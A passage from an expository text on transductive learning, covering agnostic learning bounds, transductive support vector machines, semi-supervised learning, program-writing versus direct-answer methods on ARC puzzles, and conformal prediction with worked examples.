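Usually no rule in the class labels everything correctly. Learning theorists call this setting *agnostic* and judge a learner by its *excess error*, its error minus that of the best rule in the class. In the agnostic version of the game, which Asilis and co-authors formulated, the adversary may choose any labels.

The conversion into the game now has a problem, because excess error can be negative. Suppose the best rule errs on 30 per cent of the n objects. An inductive method that memorises its training examples is right about the 63 per cent that the draws include. It could be wrong about 81 per cent of the others and still have an overall error of 30 per cent, so its excess error would be zero. But in the game the learner always labels an object whose label it hasn't seen, so its error there would be 81 per cent. The simple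 remedy is to train on n draws from a much larger set of n/ε objects. The draws then rarely include the hidden example, and correct answers from memory offset few of the errors on unseen objects. With ε = 0.05, the learner needs twenty times as many examples.

Dughmi, Kalayci and York (2024), in *Is Transductive Learning Equivalent to PAC Learning?*, showed that converting from the game to an (ε, δ) guarantee does not require that factor of 1/ε. Their conversion trains on overlapping training sets, as before, but then tests the candidate rules on fresh examples and keeps the best one instead of combining them, which can magnify their errors. It needs as many examples as the game requires for an excess of ε/4, plus a number of order (1/ε²)·log(1/(εδ)).

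For the other direction, they settled the two-label case directly, without a conversion, by calculating how well the best learner does in the game. The hardest labels for the learner are coin tosses. Take 100 objects and a class with only two rules, "all A" and "all B". If the adversary tosses a coin for each label, any learner has an even chance of getting the hidden one wrong. The better of the two rules, chosen with hindsight, is wrong on only about 46 of the 100 labels on average, so the learner's excess error is about 4 percentage points. A richer class can fit random labels more closely, which increases the learner's excess error. In general, the excess is of order √(d/n), the same as for the best inductive learners.

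For more than two labels, Dughmi still described a gap of order 1/ε as possible in April 2025. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction*, closed it in August 2026, apart from logarithmic factors and even for infinitely many labels. The best excess error in the game is of order

d_DS/n + √(d_N/n)

which matches the best (ε, δ) learners. The *Natarajan dimension* d_N is the largest number of objects for which one can name two labels each, such that the class contains every combination of them. The *DS dimension* d_DS (after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz) asks for less. It is the largest number of objects that have a finite set of labellings in which every labelling can change at any one object, and only there, without leaving the set. With two labels, both are equal to the VC dimension. In the committee problem both are 1, however many people there are. The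 result covers predictions that are simply right or wrong. For other measures of loss, such as the distance between a predicted and a true number, a general conversion without the factor of 1/ε is still missing.

A rule trained on all the visible labels can be wrong at exactly the hidden one, as happened with the rectangles. Dewasurendra's proof avoids this problem by having the learner use only three random blocks of visible examples, each about a quarter of the total, and ignore the other visible labels. The hidden example is then a random member of a large block that played no part in the training, so a rule that is wrong about only one object in that block is unlikely to be wrong about the hidden one. The learner builds a finite list of candidate rules from the first training block, uses the second to draw up a short menu of possible labels for each object, and uses the third to choose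 one rule. It then applies that rule to the object with the missing label, so the learner that closes the gap takes an inductive step followed by a deductive one.

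## What do experiments show about the two routes?

Experiments on transduction have addressed two separate questions. The first is whether a method predicts better when it uses the new, unlabelled objects as data. Researchers have studied this since the late 1990s, mostly with documents and handwritten digits. The second is whether a method predicts better when it first states a rule, and the best evidence on that comes from visual puzzles.

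### The transductive support vector machine

An ordinary support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the old examples with the widest margin. The transductive version chooses labels for the new objects that allow the widest margin between the classes when old and new objects are taken together. With one measurement per object, the transductive version is the widest-gap method. With more measurements, the boundary can also tilt, so it can pass between crowded regions in many more ways.

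In principle, one can try every possible string of labels for the new objects, train an ordinary support vector machine as if each string were correct, and keep the string with the widest margin. But 20 new objects have more than a million possible strings, and for 3,299 new objects the number of strings has 994 digits.

Practical versions let some objects lie inside the margin at a cost. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the score of object x, which is zero on the boundary and 1 or −1 at the edges of the margin. The method minimizes

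½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + C* Σ max(0, 1 − |f(xⱼ)|)

where the first sum runs over the old examples, with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, and the second over the new objects. A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin, and C and C* set the price of violating it. The first two terms make up the ordinary support vector machine, whose cost has a single valley. The last term makes the problem hard. A new object may take whichever label is cheaper, so it costs nothing far from the boundary on either side and most when it lies exactly on it. To move the boundary from one sparse region to another, a search has to push it through the objects in between, where the cost is higher. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck.

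Thorsten Joachims made the method practical in 1999, in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*. His procedure trains an ordinary support vector machine on the old examples and uses it to label the new objects, with the number in each class fixed in advance. Without that limit, the widest margin may put nearly all the new objects on one side. The procedure then retrains with the new objects included at a tiny weight C*. If swapping the labels of two new objects from opposite classes would lower the training objective, it swaps them and retrains. When no swap helps, it raises C* and repeats the process until the new objects have their full weight. The procedure always stops, but it may not find the best labelling.

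In *Branch and Bound for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines* (2006), Olivier Chapelle, Vikas Sindhwani and Sathiya Keerthi computed exact solutions for small data sets. These sometimes predicted very well where the usual approximate searches failed completely, so a bad result can come from the search rather than from the objects.

### Two experiments from 1999

Joachims gave his program 17 labelled news stories from Reuters and 3,299 unlabelled ones to classify by topic. He scored it by the break-even point, where the percentage of selected stories that belong to the topic equals the percentage of the topic's stories that the program selects. Averaged over ten topics, the score was 48.4 for the ordinary support vector machine and 60.8 for the transductive one. On university web pages, with 9 labelled pages and 3,957 unlabelled ones, the average rose from 57.2 to 62.4. The gains were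 largest when labels were scarce, and on some tasks the transductive machine needed a twentieth as many labelled documents as the ordinary one.

Text suits the transductive method because related words occur together. Suppose the only labelled physics story contains the word "atom". One unlabelled story contains "atom" and "nuclear", and another contains "nuclear" but not "atom". The second unlabelled story may share no useful word with the labelled one, but the first links them because it contains both words. An ordinary support vector machine cannot use this link because it is trained only on labelled stories.

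The average for web pages combines a large gain with a large loss. The score for course pages rose from 68.7 to 93.8, while that for research project pages fell from 37.5 to 18.4. Joachims conjectured that the project pages mostly described the subject of the research, so that the widest margin separated pages by subject rather than by whether they described a project.

Chapelle and colleagues tested another method in the same year, for predicting numbers as well as classes. They started from *ridge regression*, which fits a weighted sum of simple functions to the examples and penalizes large weights. A standard measure of such a fit is the *leave-one-out* error, which is found by removing one example, fitting the rest, measuring the error on the removed example, and repeating this for every example. The transductive method treats the unknown labels as variables and chooses the values that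 minimize the leave-one-out error on old and new examples together, with a penalty for values far from the predictions of ordinary ridge regression. This problem has a closed-form solution, unlike the one the transductive support vector machine solves.

The experiments compared the transductive method with ridge regression on Boston house prices, using 100 random divisions into 481 training examples and 25 test objects, and on a simulated robot arm, using 64 training examples and 256 test objects. The transductive method had the lower error on the house prices. On both data sets its error fell as the batch of test objects grew, and on the robot arm it beat ridge regression when the batch was large. Ordinary ridge regression can't benefit from a larger batch, so this trend is good evidence that the transductive method used information from the test objects. The size of its advantage is less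 certain, because the experimenters fixed an extra setting of the method by hand and varied the robot-arm batch size at a different function width from the one that leave-one-out had selected for ridge regression.

For classification, a version of the method made fewer errors than a support vector machine on six of seven data sets and tied on the seventh. On postal digits (0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 317 training examples), its error rate was 4.7 per cent, against 5.5 per cent for the support vector machine. On four of the other data sets, the difference was 0.3 percentage points or less. The table has no results for the same simple classifier trained without the test objects, so some of the advantage could come from the classifier itself.

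### When the clusters mislead

These methods rely on the *cluster assumption*, that objects of one class form clusters and that sparse regions separate the classes. If the assumption held perfectly and a method could find the clusters from the new objects, it would need the old examples only to label the clusters, and one example per cluster would be enough.

The benchmark in the book *Semi-Supervised Learning* includes two artificial data sets designed to test this. In one, each class is a single round cloud of points. The other has four clouds in two pairs that lie far apart, and each pair contains one cloud from each class. The emptiest region is between the pairs, so a boundary there puts half of each class on each side and classifies only half the points correctly. The table gives error rates for these data sets and for two real ones from the benchmark.

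| Data set | Ordinary, 10 labels | Transductive, 10 labels | Ordinary, 100 labels | Transductive, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful clusters | 47.3% | 24.7% | 23.1% | 18.5% |
| Misleading clusters | 46.7% | 50.1% | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Newsgroup texts | 45.4% | 31.2% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 20.0% | 25.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With ten labels, the transductive support vector machine nearly halved the error on tasks where the clusters matched the classes, but did no better than chance when the clusters and classes differed. The digits task set 2 and 5 against the other eight digits, so neither class was a single cluster, and using the new objects also increased the error there. With 100 labels, the harm disappeared because the misleading boundary now conflicted with the labeled examples, but the large gains also shrank. Using the new objects therefore helps most, and carries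 the most risk, when there are too few labels to test the cluster assumption.

### The dispute over unlabelled data

Tong Zhang and Frank Oles argued in 2000, in *A Probability Analysis on the Value of Unlabeled Data for Classification Problems*, that whether unlabelled objects can help depends on the kind of model. Many classifiers model only how the label depends on the object. If α stands for the unknown parameters, the probability of an example is then

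P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x, α)

Unlabelled objects provide information about P(x), but α doesn't appear there, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty about α. They can help if α also determines where the objects lie. For example, if each class follows a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the unlabelled objects cluster around the two means and so help to locate them. Support vector machines model only the boundary, and Zhang and Oles doubted that the transductive version would help in general.

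Their argument doesn't contradict Joachims's results. The last term of the transductive objective penalizes boundaries that pass through crowded regions, which supplies the missing link between P(x) and the labels. This link is an assumption that news topics satisfy fairly well, and the disagreement is about how often other data satisfy it.

Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu and Dávid Pál sharpened the criticism in 2008, in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* They gave the learner complete knowledge of how the objects are distributed, which is more than any batch of test objects could supply. For cut-off rules and other simple classes on a line, with a smooth distribution, this knowledge reduced the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that something similar holds for every hypothesis class. Like the worst-case lower bounds for transduction,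 the result assumes no connection between the clusters and the labels.

They also showed that the sparsest region can be the wrong place for a boundary even when each class is a single cluster. Suppose a blood measurement has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in healthy patients, mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in sick patients, and the two groups are equally common. The best cut-off is about 1.7, which misclassifies 8.5 per cent of patients. Because the sick group is more spread out, the sparsest point between the groups is higher, at about 2.4, and a cut-off there misclassifies 10.7 per cent. Data from more unlabelled patients would only help locate the sparsest point more precisely.

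### Can a method promise to do no harm?

In 2011, Yu-Feng Li and Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed a cautious version in *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*. Their method collects several different labellings with wide margins and treats each as possibly true. It then chooses the final labels that maximize the worst-case improvement over the ordinary support vector machine.

Suppose the ordinary machine labels four new objects AABB, and the wide-margin candidates are ABBB and BBBB. If the method outputs ABBB, it makes one error fewer than the ordinary machine whichever candidate is true. If it outputs BBBB, it makes two fewer errors when BBBB is true but no fewer when ABBB is true. The method chooses the labelling with the largest guaranteed improvement, so it outputs ABBB, changing only the second label, which is wrong under both candidates. It can always keep the ordinary machine's labels, for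 an improvement of zero, so it can't do worse than the ordinary machine as long as the true labelling is one of the candidates. This condition is a form of the cluster assumption.

Jesse Krijthe and Marco Loog studied linear classifiers in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-Based Losses in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018). They showed that if the loss never rises as an object moves further onto the correct side of the boundary, as with the support vector machine's loss, no method can guarantee to improve on the ordinary classifier for every possible labelling of the unlabelled objects. Guaranteed improvements are possible for some losses that also penalize scores that are too high, such as squared error. Both results concern the loss that the classifier minimizes, not its number of mistakes.

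None of these experiments is evidence for avoiding a rule, because the transductive support vector machine also produces one. To find out whether producing a rule matters, researchers have to give two methods the same data and let only one of them produce a rule.

### Programs and direct answers on the same puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. A puzzle might require copying the largest shape or extending a pattern until it hits a wall. Each puzzle is a separate prediction problem with a very small training set, in which the input grid is the object and the output grid is the label. A method usually gets two attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right.

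One way to solve such a puzzle is to write a program that turns each old input into its output, then run it on the new input. The program is a rule in the full sense, since anyone can read it and apply it to other grids. Another way is to produce the new output grid directly.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B is a language model with eight billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text and code. For induction, one copy learned to write the program behind each puzzle. For transduction, the other learned to output the answer grid. To create the training puzzles, the researchers wrote 100 programs that solve ARC puzzles and generate fresh inputs for them, then had another language model vary and recombine these programs into about 100,000 new puzzles.

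On 400 puzzles outside the training data, the program writer produced 2,048 programs per puzzle, discarded those that failed on the old examples, and used the rest to predict. It solved 18.8 per cent of the puzzles, and the direct network solved 15.3 per cent. Each failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, networks of the same kind solved much the same puzzles, so luck in training doesn't explain why the two kinds solved different ones.

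The program writer was better at counting, exact calculation and puzzles that combine several operations, while the direct network was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. A few lines of code can count shapes reliably, but it is hard to write code for every way a ragged shape might look tall.

This division of labour is surprising in theory, because the direct network also has a rule, though a hidden one. Li and colleagues point out that the two networks should converge with unlimited training data. The experiment therefore shows how having to write a rule down affects what a network learns from limited data.

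Which network solved more puzzles depended on the quality of the data. The order reversed in an otherwise similar run where a weaker language model wrote the descriptions of the synthetic puzzles, with the program writer scoring 11.1 per cent and the direct network 13.5 per cent.

### Local learning and test-time training

The strongest direct methods also use *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights for each new problem before it produces an answer. Léon Bottou and Vapnik published an early form of this idea in *Local Learning Algorithms* (1992). For each new object, their method finds the nearest training examples, trains a simple classifier only on those, labels the object and discards the classifier. Nearest neighbours is the extreme case in which the classifier just returns the most common label among those examples. At the other extreme, the neighbourhood includes the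 whole training set, and the method learns one rule for all objects.

Bottou and Vapnik argued that a classifier too simple for the whole problem can work within a neighbourhood of moderate size, so the best choice need not be a very small neighbourhood or the whole training set. They tested this on handwritten digits, using an existing neural network to describe each image and training a new final layer on nearby training examples for every test digit. The error rate fell from 5.1 to 3.3 per cent.

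Moritz Hardt and Yu Sun applied nearly the same method to language models in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2024). For each test passage, they retrieved similar passages from a large collection and briefly trained the model on them. Training on as few as 20 retrieved passages, with one step for each, clearly improved prediction on more than 20 kinds of text. In *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2025), Jonas Hübotter and co-authors showed that the most similar passages tend to repeat one another, and that choosing passages to avoid this repetition works better.

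On ARC, the puzzle's own examples play the part of the neighbourhood. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe the steps for NVARC, a direct-answer system that won the main ARC competition in 2025:

1. The system makes 128 variants of the puzzle's examples by rotating and reflecting the grids and exchanging colours.
2. It trains a small set of additional weights on these variants, which takes between 3 and 15 minutes per puzzle.
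3. It presents the new input in 16 rotated, reflected and recoloured versions and collects every output that the network considers probable enough.
4. It turns these outputs back to the original orientation and colours, and submits the two that score best across the versions.

ARC researchers call this transduction because it produces no program, but the training step is inductive in Gammerman and Vovk's terms. It uses only the old examples, and the adjusted network would give an output for any further input to the same puzzle. The rule is stored as weights that people can't read.

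Vakde's system in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* is closer to Vapnik's original problem. It trains a small network from scratch on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with only the answers to the evaluation puzzles hidden, so its training data includes the new inputs. It solved 44 per cent of the original ARC puzzles. Since the evaluation puzzles also come with solved examples, we can't tell from that score how much the unlabelled inputs contributed.

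### Where the gains came from

Li and colleagues also trained larger versions on 400,000 synthetic puzzles and reported results for several of the additions separately. In the table, *reranking* means comparing candidate answers across altered versions of the puzzle, as in the last step of the NVARC procedure.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Programs, 20,000 per puzzle | 38.0% |
| Direct answer | 29.1% |
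| Direct answer with reranking | 35.3% |
| Direct answer with test-time training | 39.3% |
| Direct answer with both | 43.0% |
| Programs first, direct answer with both if no program fits | 56.8% |

The direct network scored nine points below the program writer without the two additions and five points above it with them. This 14-point change came from extra computation on each puzzle, not from leaving out the rule, since the direct network left out the rule in both cases.

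The program writer also needed a great deal of computation. In a version that used less, with fewer than 400 programs per puzzle and no test-time training, programs solved 14 per cent of the puzzles and direct answers solved 32 per cent. Which route does better therefore depends on how much computation each receives, and an equal amount is hard to define because one route uses it to write programs and the other to change weights. Test-time training can also be used with programs, and Nguyen and Trinh mention a system named SOAR that trains a program writer on its own earlier attempts.

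The combined system's score is more informative. It is almost 14 points higher than that of the better method alone, as one would expect if the two methods solve different puzzles. The combined system uses the computation of both, but using the extra computation on just one method probably would not have produced the same gain, because networks of the same kind consistently solved the same puzzles.

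Li and colleagues found further support in a system by Ekin Akyürek and co-authors that combined better test-time training with the program writer from Li's group. It solved 61.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 47.1 per cent without the Li group's models. Li and colleagues concluded that sophisticated test-time training doesn't fully replace programs. But the lower-scoring version also lacked their direct-answer network, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the programs added.

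The number of new objects also affects the choice. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) compares a language model's direct answers with those of a program picked at random from the ones that fit the old examples. The direct answers were more accurate on two sets of problems, one of them a one-dimensional version of ARC, and less accurate on a set of programming exercises. But each direct answer requires another run of the language model, while a finished program can label a thousand more objects with almost no computation. The paper proposes a method that combines the two: it groups the candidate programs by their outputs on the new inputs, much as Vapnik grouped rules by their labellings, and then uses direct predictions on a few chosen inputs to eliminate groups.

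### The puzzles in late 2026

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best systems using only one route that year scored around 40 per cent on the original puzzles, and that every leading system combined the two. By November 2026, both the original puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, were nearly solved. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competitions, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the original puzzles and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. These scores don't show which route is better, because such models usually produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may or may not include a rule.

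The competition is more revealing, because entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware and many publish their methods. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25 per cent, and that three other teams exceeded 85 per cent.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the highest-ranked systems, in which several agents independently write and test programs for a puzzle. Each agent is a copy of a language model with its own workspace. Another step then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed output grids themselves, so the system isn't purely inductive. It scored 87.2 per cent on the public leaderboard.

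Nguyen and Trinh's results show how much of such a score can depend on things other than the route. They ran three open models under the competition's limits. NVARC's direct-answer model averaged 29.0 per cent, and further training on real puzzles and better scheduling raised this to 33.1. Adding 95,993 synthetic puzzles gave no improvement. A larger model that reasons before answering went from 26.8 to 44.0 per cent, mostly because of a better procedure for running it, which included writing a program after each answer and checking the program on the examples. But before any of their training, the same model had scored 42.4 per cent without the twelve-hour time limit, so much of the procedure's gain came from fitting existing ability into that time.

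Their best result, 56.7 per cent, came from the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a tool for checking programs. Frieder's system uses the same model and also tests programs, but scored 30 points higher. Frieder attributes the system's performance to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, with no single decisive component.

Similar caution applies to small gains from combining the routes. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program finder that uses no neural network. It solved 13.3 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and together with NVARC it scored 31.5 per cent on the competition leaderboard. That is 2.6 points above the average that Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC alone, but they also found that identical runs of such a system vary with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

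A rule can also be written in plain English. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, replaced Python programs with English instructions and in 2025 scored 79.6 per cent on the original puzzles, against 53.6 per cent for the Python version in December 2024. The underlying language models had improved greatly in between, so the switch to English doesn't account for the whole gain. English can express perceptual ideas that are awkward to write in code, but a language model then has to carry out the deductive step and may misapply a correct rule.

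Explicit rules appear to help most when one rule has to support many predictions. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had a language model write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games with this arrangement and 13 per cent without it. The arrangement also added planning and a second attempt at games that had gone badly, so the program accounts for only part of the difference. Still, a player can use the same program to predict the results of dozens of possible moves.

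Anyone can also test a program on the old examples before relying on it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, about 9 per cent of the programs that fitted all the old examples were still wrong about the new input. But Nguyen and Trinh found that answers from programs that passed were right unusually often, so the test helps to identify which predictions to trust. A directly predicted grid cannot be tested this way because it comes with no program to run, and the network produces a grid for every puzzle, including those it cannot solve.

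## How can a prediction carry an error rate when there is no rule?

An error rate is normally the share of objects that a rule labels wrongly, so a label predicted directly, without a rule, seems to have none. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik found a way to give such a label an error rate between 1996 and 1998, when all three worked at Royal Holloway, University of London.

A support vector machine puts every object on one side of a boundary or the other, so a digit 2 that looks almost like a 7 gets the same label as a perfect 2. In a 1996 lecture, Gammerman explained that he wanted each prediction to come with a degree of confidence, but he knew of no efficient inductive procedure for finding it.

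### Counting support vectors

The boundary of a support vector machine depends only on its *support vectors*, the few examples that lie on the edge of the margin or violate it. Vapnik had already used this fact to show that the machine's probability of error on a new object is at most the expected number of support vectors among the n old examples and the new one, divided by n + 1. But the expected number depends on the unknown probability distribution, so nobody could calculate this limit from the data.

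*Learning by Transduction* replaces the expected number of support vectors with an actual count. The method trains a machine on each of two "pictures", one with the new object labelled A and the other with it labelled B. Suppose the B picture contains 1,000 examples, of which 50 are support vectors, and the new example is one of the 50. If B is the true label, the new example is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so it had only a 5 per cent chance of being a support vector. Either the label is not B or something fairly improbable has happened. The method therefore predicts A with 95 per cent confidence. The paper compares getting such a prediction wrong to winning £20 with a £1 ticket in a fair lottery.

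The new example is always a support vector in at least one picture. If it were a support vector in neither, removing it would leave both boundaries unchanged, so they would be the same. The new object would then have to lie beyond the margin on both sides of that boundary at once, which is impossible.

The new object can, however, be a support vector in both pictures, and then the method works less well. In the nine-example problem, if the machine allows no margin violations, the support vectors are 5 and 8 when the new object 5 is labelled A, and 4 and 5 when it is labelled B. Each picture has two support vectors out of ten, so the method can't choose between the labels. It doesn't take into account that the gap between the classes is three times as wide in the A picture.

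When the counts differ, the method chooses the label whose picture has more support vectors, because that makes the new example's position less surprising. In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s with 800 training digits and 100 test digits, it made five errors and left one digit undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one error. The researchers explained that correctly labelled data usually need few support vectors, so the picture with more of them tends to be the wrong one.

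They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used the pictures only to rate their reliability. Average confidence was 90 per cent for a group of 93 digits that the machine classified correctly and 91 per cent for a group of six that included its one error, so confidence alone did not distinguish the two groups. A second number, which the paper calls *possibility*, averaged 100 per cent for the 93 digits and 9 per cent for the six. Possibility is low when the new example is a support vector in both pictures and both have few support vectors, so that neither label looks plausible.

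The paper also proposed a finer measure. Training a support vector machine assigns each example a number called a Lagrange multiplier, which is zero for examples that don't affect the boundary and large for those that fit badly. Comparing the new example's multiplier with the average would use more information than checking only whether the example is a support vector. The next step was to compare ranks instead of averages and to allow any measure of how strange an example looks. Vovk (2025) recalls in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* that Vapnik's full-hearted acceptance of the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed quickly led to this development. Vovk had studied how that assumption differs from exchangeability as a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in the 1980s, and the method turned out to need only exchangeability.

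### Full conformal prediction

A *nonconformity score* is a number that says how strange an example looks beside the others. It can come from almost any prediction method, but it must not depend on the order of the examples. If two examples change places, their scores must change places with them. Given such a score, n old examples and an error rate ε, *full conformal prediction* works as follows:

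1. Give the new object a candidate label Y and add it to the training set.
2. Calculate the score of every example in the enlarged set.
3. Find the share of examples that are at least as strange as the new one, counting the new one itself. This share is the *p-value* of Y.
4. Do the same for every other candidate label, and output the set of labels whose p-values are greater than ε.

If α₁, …, αₙ are the scores of the old examples and αₙ₊₁ is the score of the new one, the p-value is

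p(Y) = (number of i from 1 to n + 1 with αᵢ ≥ αₙ₊₁) / (n + 1)

The 1998 method is a special case in which support vectors score 1 and all other examples score 0. If the new example is a support vector, the p-value is the fraction of examples that are support vectors. Otherwise, the p-value is 1.

Gammerman and Vovk also give a score based on nearest neighbours, which is easy to work out by hand. In its simplest form, it is an example's distance from the nearest object with the same label, divided by its distance from the nearest object with a different label. An example surrounded by its own kind gets a low score. These are the scores for the nine examples and the new object 5:

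| Object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores if 5 is an A | 1/7 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 | **1/3** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| Scores if 5 is a B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | **3** | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/8 |

With the label A, 5 ties with 8 as the strangest example, so the p-value of A is 2/10. With the label B, 5 is the strangest by a wide margin, because its nearest other B is three times as far away as its nearest A, so the p-value of B is 1/10. At an error rate ε of 5 per cent, both p-values are greater than ε and the prediction set is {A, B}. At 15 per cent it is {A}. At 20 per cent it is empty, because the p-value of A equals ε but does not exceed it.

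The data set is too small to rule out anything at 5 per cent. Even the strangest of ten examples has a p-value of 1/10, and a p-value as low as 1/20 requires at least 19 old examples.

### Why the error rate holds

The *coverage* of a method is the probability that its prediction set contains the true label. Full conformal prediction has coverage of at least 1 − ε whenever the examples are exchangeable.

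When the candidate label is the true one, the enlarged set consists of n + 1 exchangeable examples. Because the scores don't depend on the order of the examples, the new example is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 scores. The method leaves out the true label only if its p-value is at most ε, meaning that at most ε(n + 1) of the examples are at least as strange as the new one. At most ε(n + 1) examples in any set of n + 1 can meet that condition, so the probability that the method leaves out the true label is at most ε.

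With ten examples, counting the new one, and ε at 15 per cent, ε(n + 1) is 1.5, so at most one example can be strange enough for the method to leave out its label. The probability of error is then at most 10 per cent, below the 15 per cent allowed. In general, guaranteed coverage changes in steps of 1/(n + 1).

Unlike Vapnik's bound for a random division, this proof does not require a hypothesis class or a count of labellings. The error rate is a property of the whole procedure, averaged over training sets and new objects, not of any rule the procedure might contain.

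The proof also doesn't assume that the score is good. A score that gave every example the same number would give every label a p-value of 1, so the prediction set would always contain all the labels and would never be wrong, but it would be useless. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) therefore separates *validity*, which holds for any score and any distribution, from *efficiency*, which means having small prediction sets and depends on both.

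*Learning by Transduction* asked whether a method could do better by assuming that examples are independent and identically distributed, rather than only exchangeable. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman later proved that the possible improvement is limited, but their result contained unspecified constants that could be extremely large. Vovk has restated the result without those constants. Any method whose prediction sets are valid for independent and identically distributed examples can be turned into a conformal one without losing much efficiency, so ranking scores sacrifices little, provided one finds the right score.

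### Confidence and credibility

When there are few possible labels, two numbers can summarize the prediction sets for all error rates. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value. The prediction's *confidence* is one minus the second-largest p-value, and its *credibility* is the largest p-value. For the new object 5, the method predicts A with a confidence of 90 per cent and a credibility of 20 per cent.

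Confidence measures the evidence against the other labels. The probability that a prediction both has at least 90 per cent confidence and is wrong is at most 10 per cent. This doesn't mean that this particular 5 has a 90 per cent chance of being an A. Credibility, which corresponds to the "possibility" of 1998, measures how well the best label fits. If the new object were 2.5, confidence would still be 90 per cent, because a B there would be the strangest of the ten examples. But credibility would rise to 90 per cent, because an A at 2.5 is quite ordinary. At 6, halfway between the groups, both labels have a p-value of 1/10, so confidence is 90 per cent and credibility only 10 per cent.

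Gammerman and Vovk calculated both numbers for a set of postal digits, using a support vector machine with 7,291 training images. They report three test digits in detail:

| True digit | Predicted digit | Largest p-value (credibility) | Second-largest p-value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.11% | 99.89% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.43% | 1.07% | 98.93% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 0.27% | 99.73% |

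The machine classified the second digit as a 4, with a confidence of almost 99 per cent. The confidence is high because the evidence against the other nine digits is strong, but the credibility is only 1.43 per cent, which means the evidence against 4 is nearly as strong. The image probably looks unlike anything in the training set. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the prediction set is empty. At 1 per cent it is {2, 4}, which omits the true label, 6. That label has a p-value of 0.38 per cent, so it enters the set only at error rates below that, and by then the set contains eight of the ten digits.

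In a published discussion of the paper, Chervonenkis used this digit to argue for a different measure of confidence, the difference between the two largest p-values. For the misread 6 it is only 0.36 per cent, which is a clear warning. It is also safe, since it can never exceed the original confidence. But it is low both for an object that fits two labels well and for an object that fits none. Reporting confidence and credibility separately distinguishes these cases, which call for different responses. A doctor who can't decide between two common diseases might order a test to tell them apart, while symptoms that match no disease in the records suggest an unusual illness or a mistake in the data.

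The same paper's example of a hospital patient with abdominal pain shows why it can be useful to look at several error rates. The pain had nine possible causes, and the largest p-values were 80.56 per cent for dyspepsia and 5.72 per cent for cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the set contains only dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. At 5 per cent it also contains cholecystitis, and at 1 per cent it contains five diagnoses, including appendicitis, whose p-value was 1.23 per cent. A doctor deciding whether to send the patient home might well want to see the largest set.

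With two possible labels, a prediction set containing both is certain to be right and an empty set is certain to be wrong, whatever the stated error rate ε. Shafer and Vovk point out that this doesn't contradict the guarantee, which describes the procedure before anyone sees the data. Someone who gets an empty set at a 5 per cent error rate knows that this prediction is one of the errors.

### When the label is a number

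If the label is a number, the method can't try every candidate because there are infinitely many, but algebra can sometimes replace the search. In 1900, students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn and counted how often one particular ball came up in each hundred draws. Their first 19 counts, which Shafer and Vovk use as an example, add up to 314 and range from 10 to 22. The task is to predict the twentieth count, y, at an error rate of 5 per cent.

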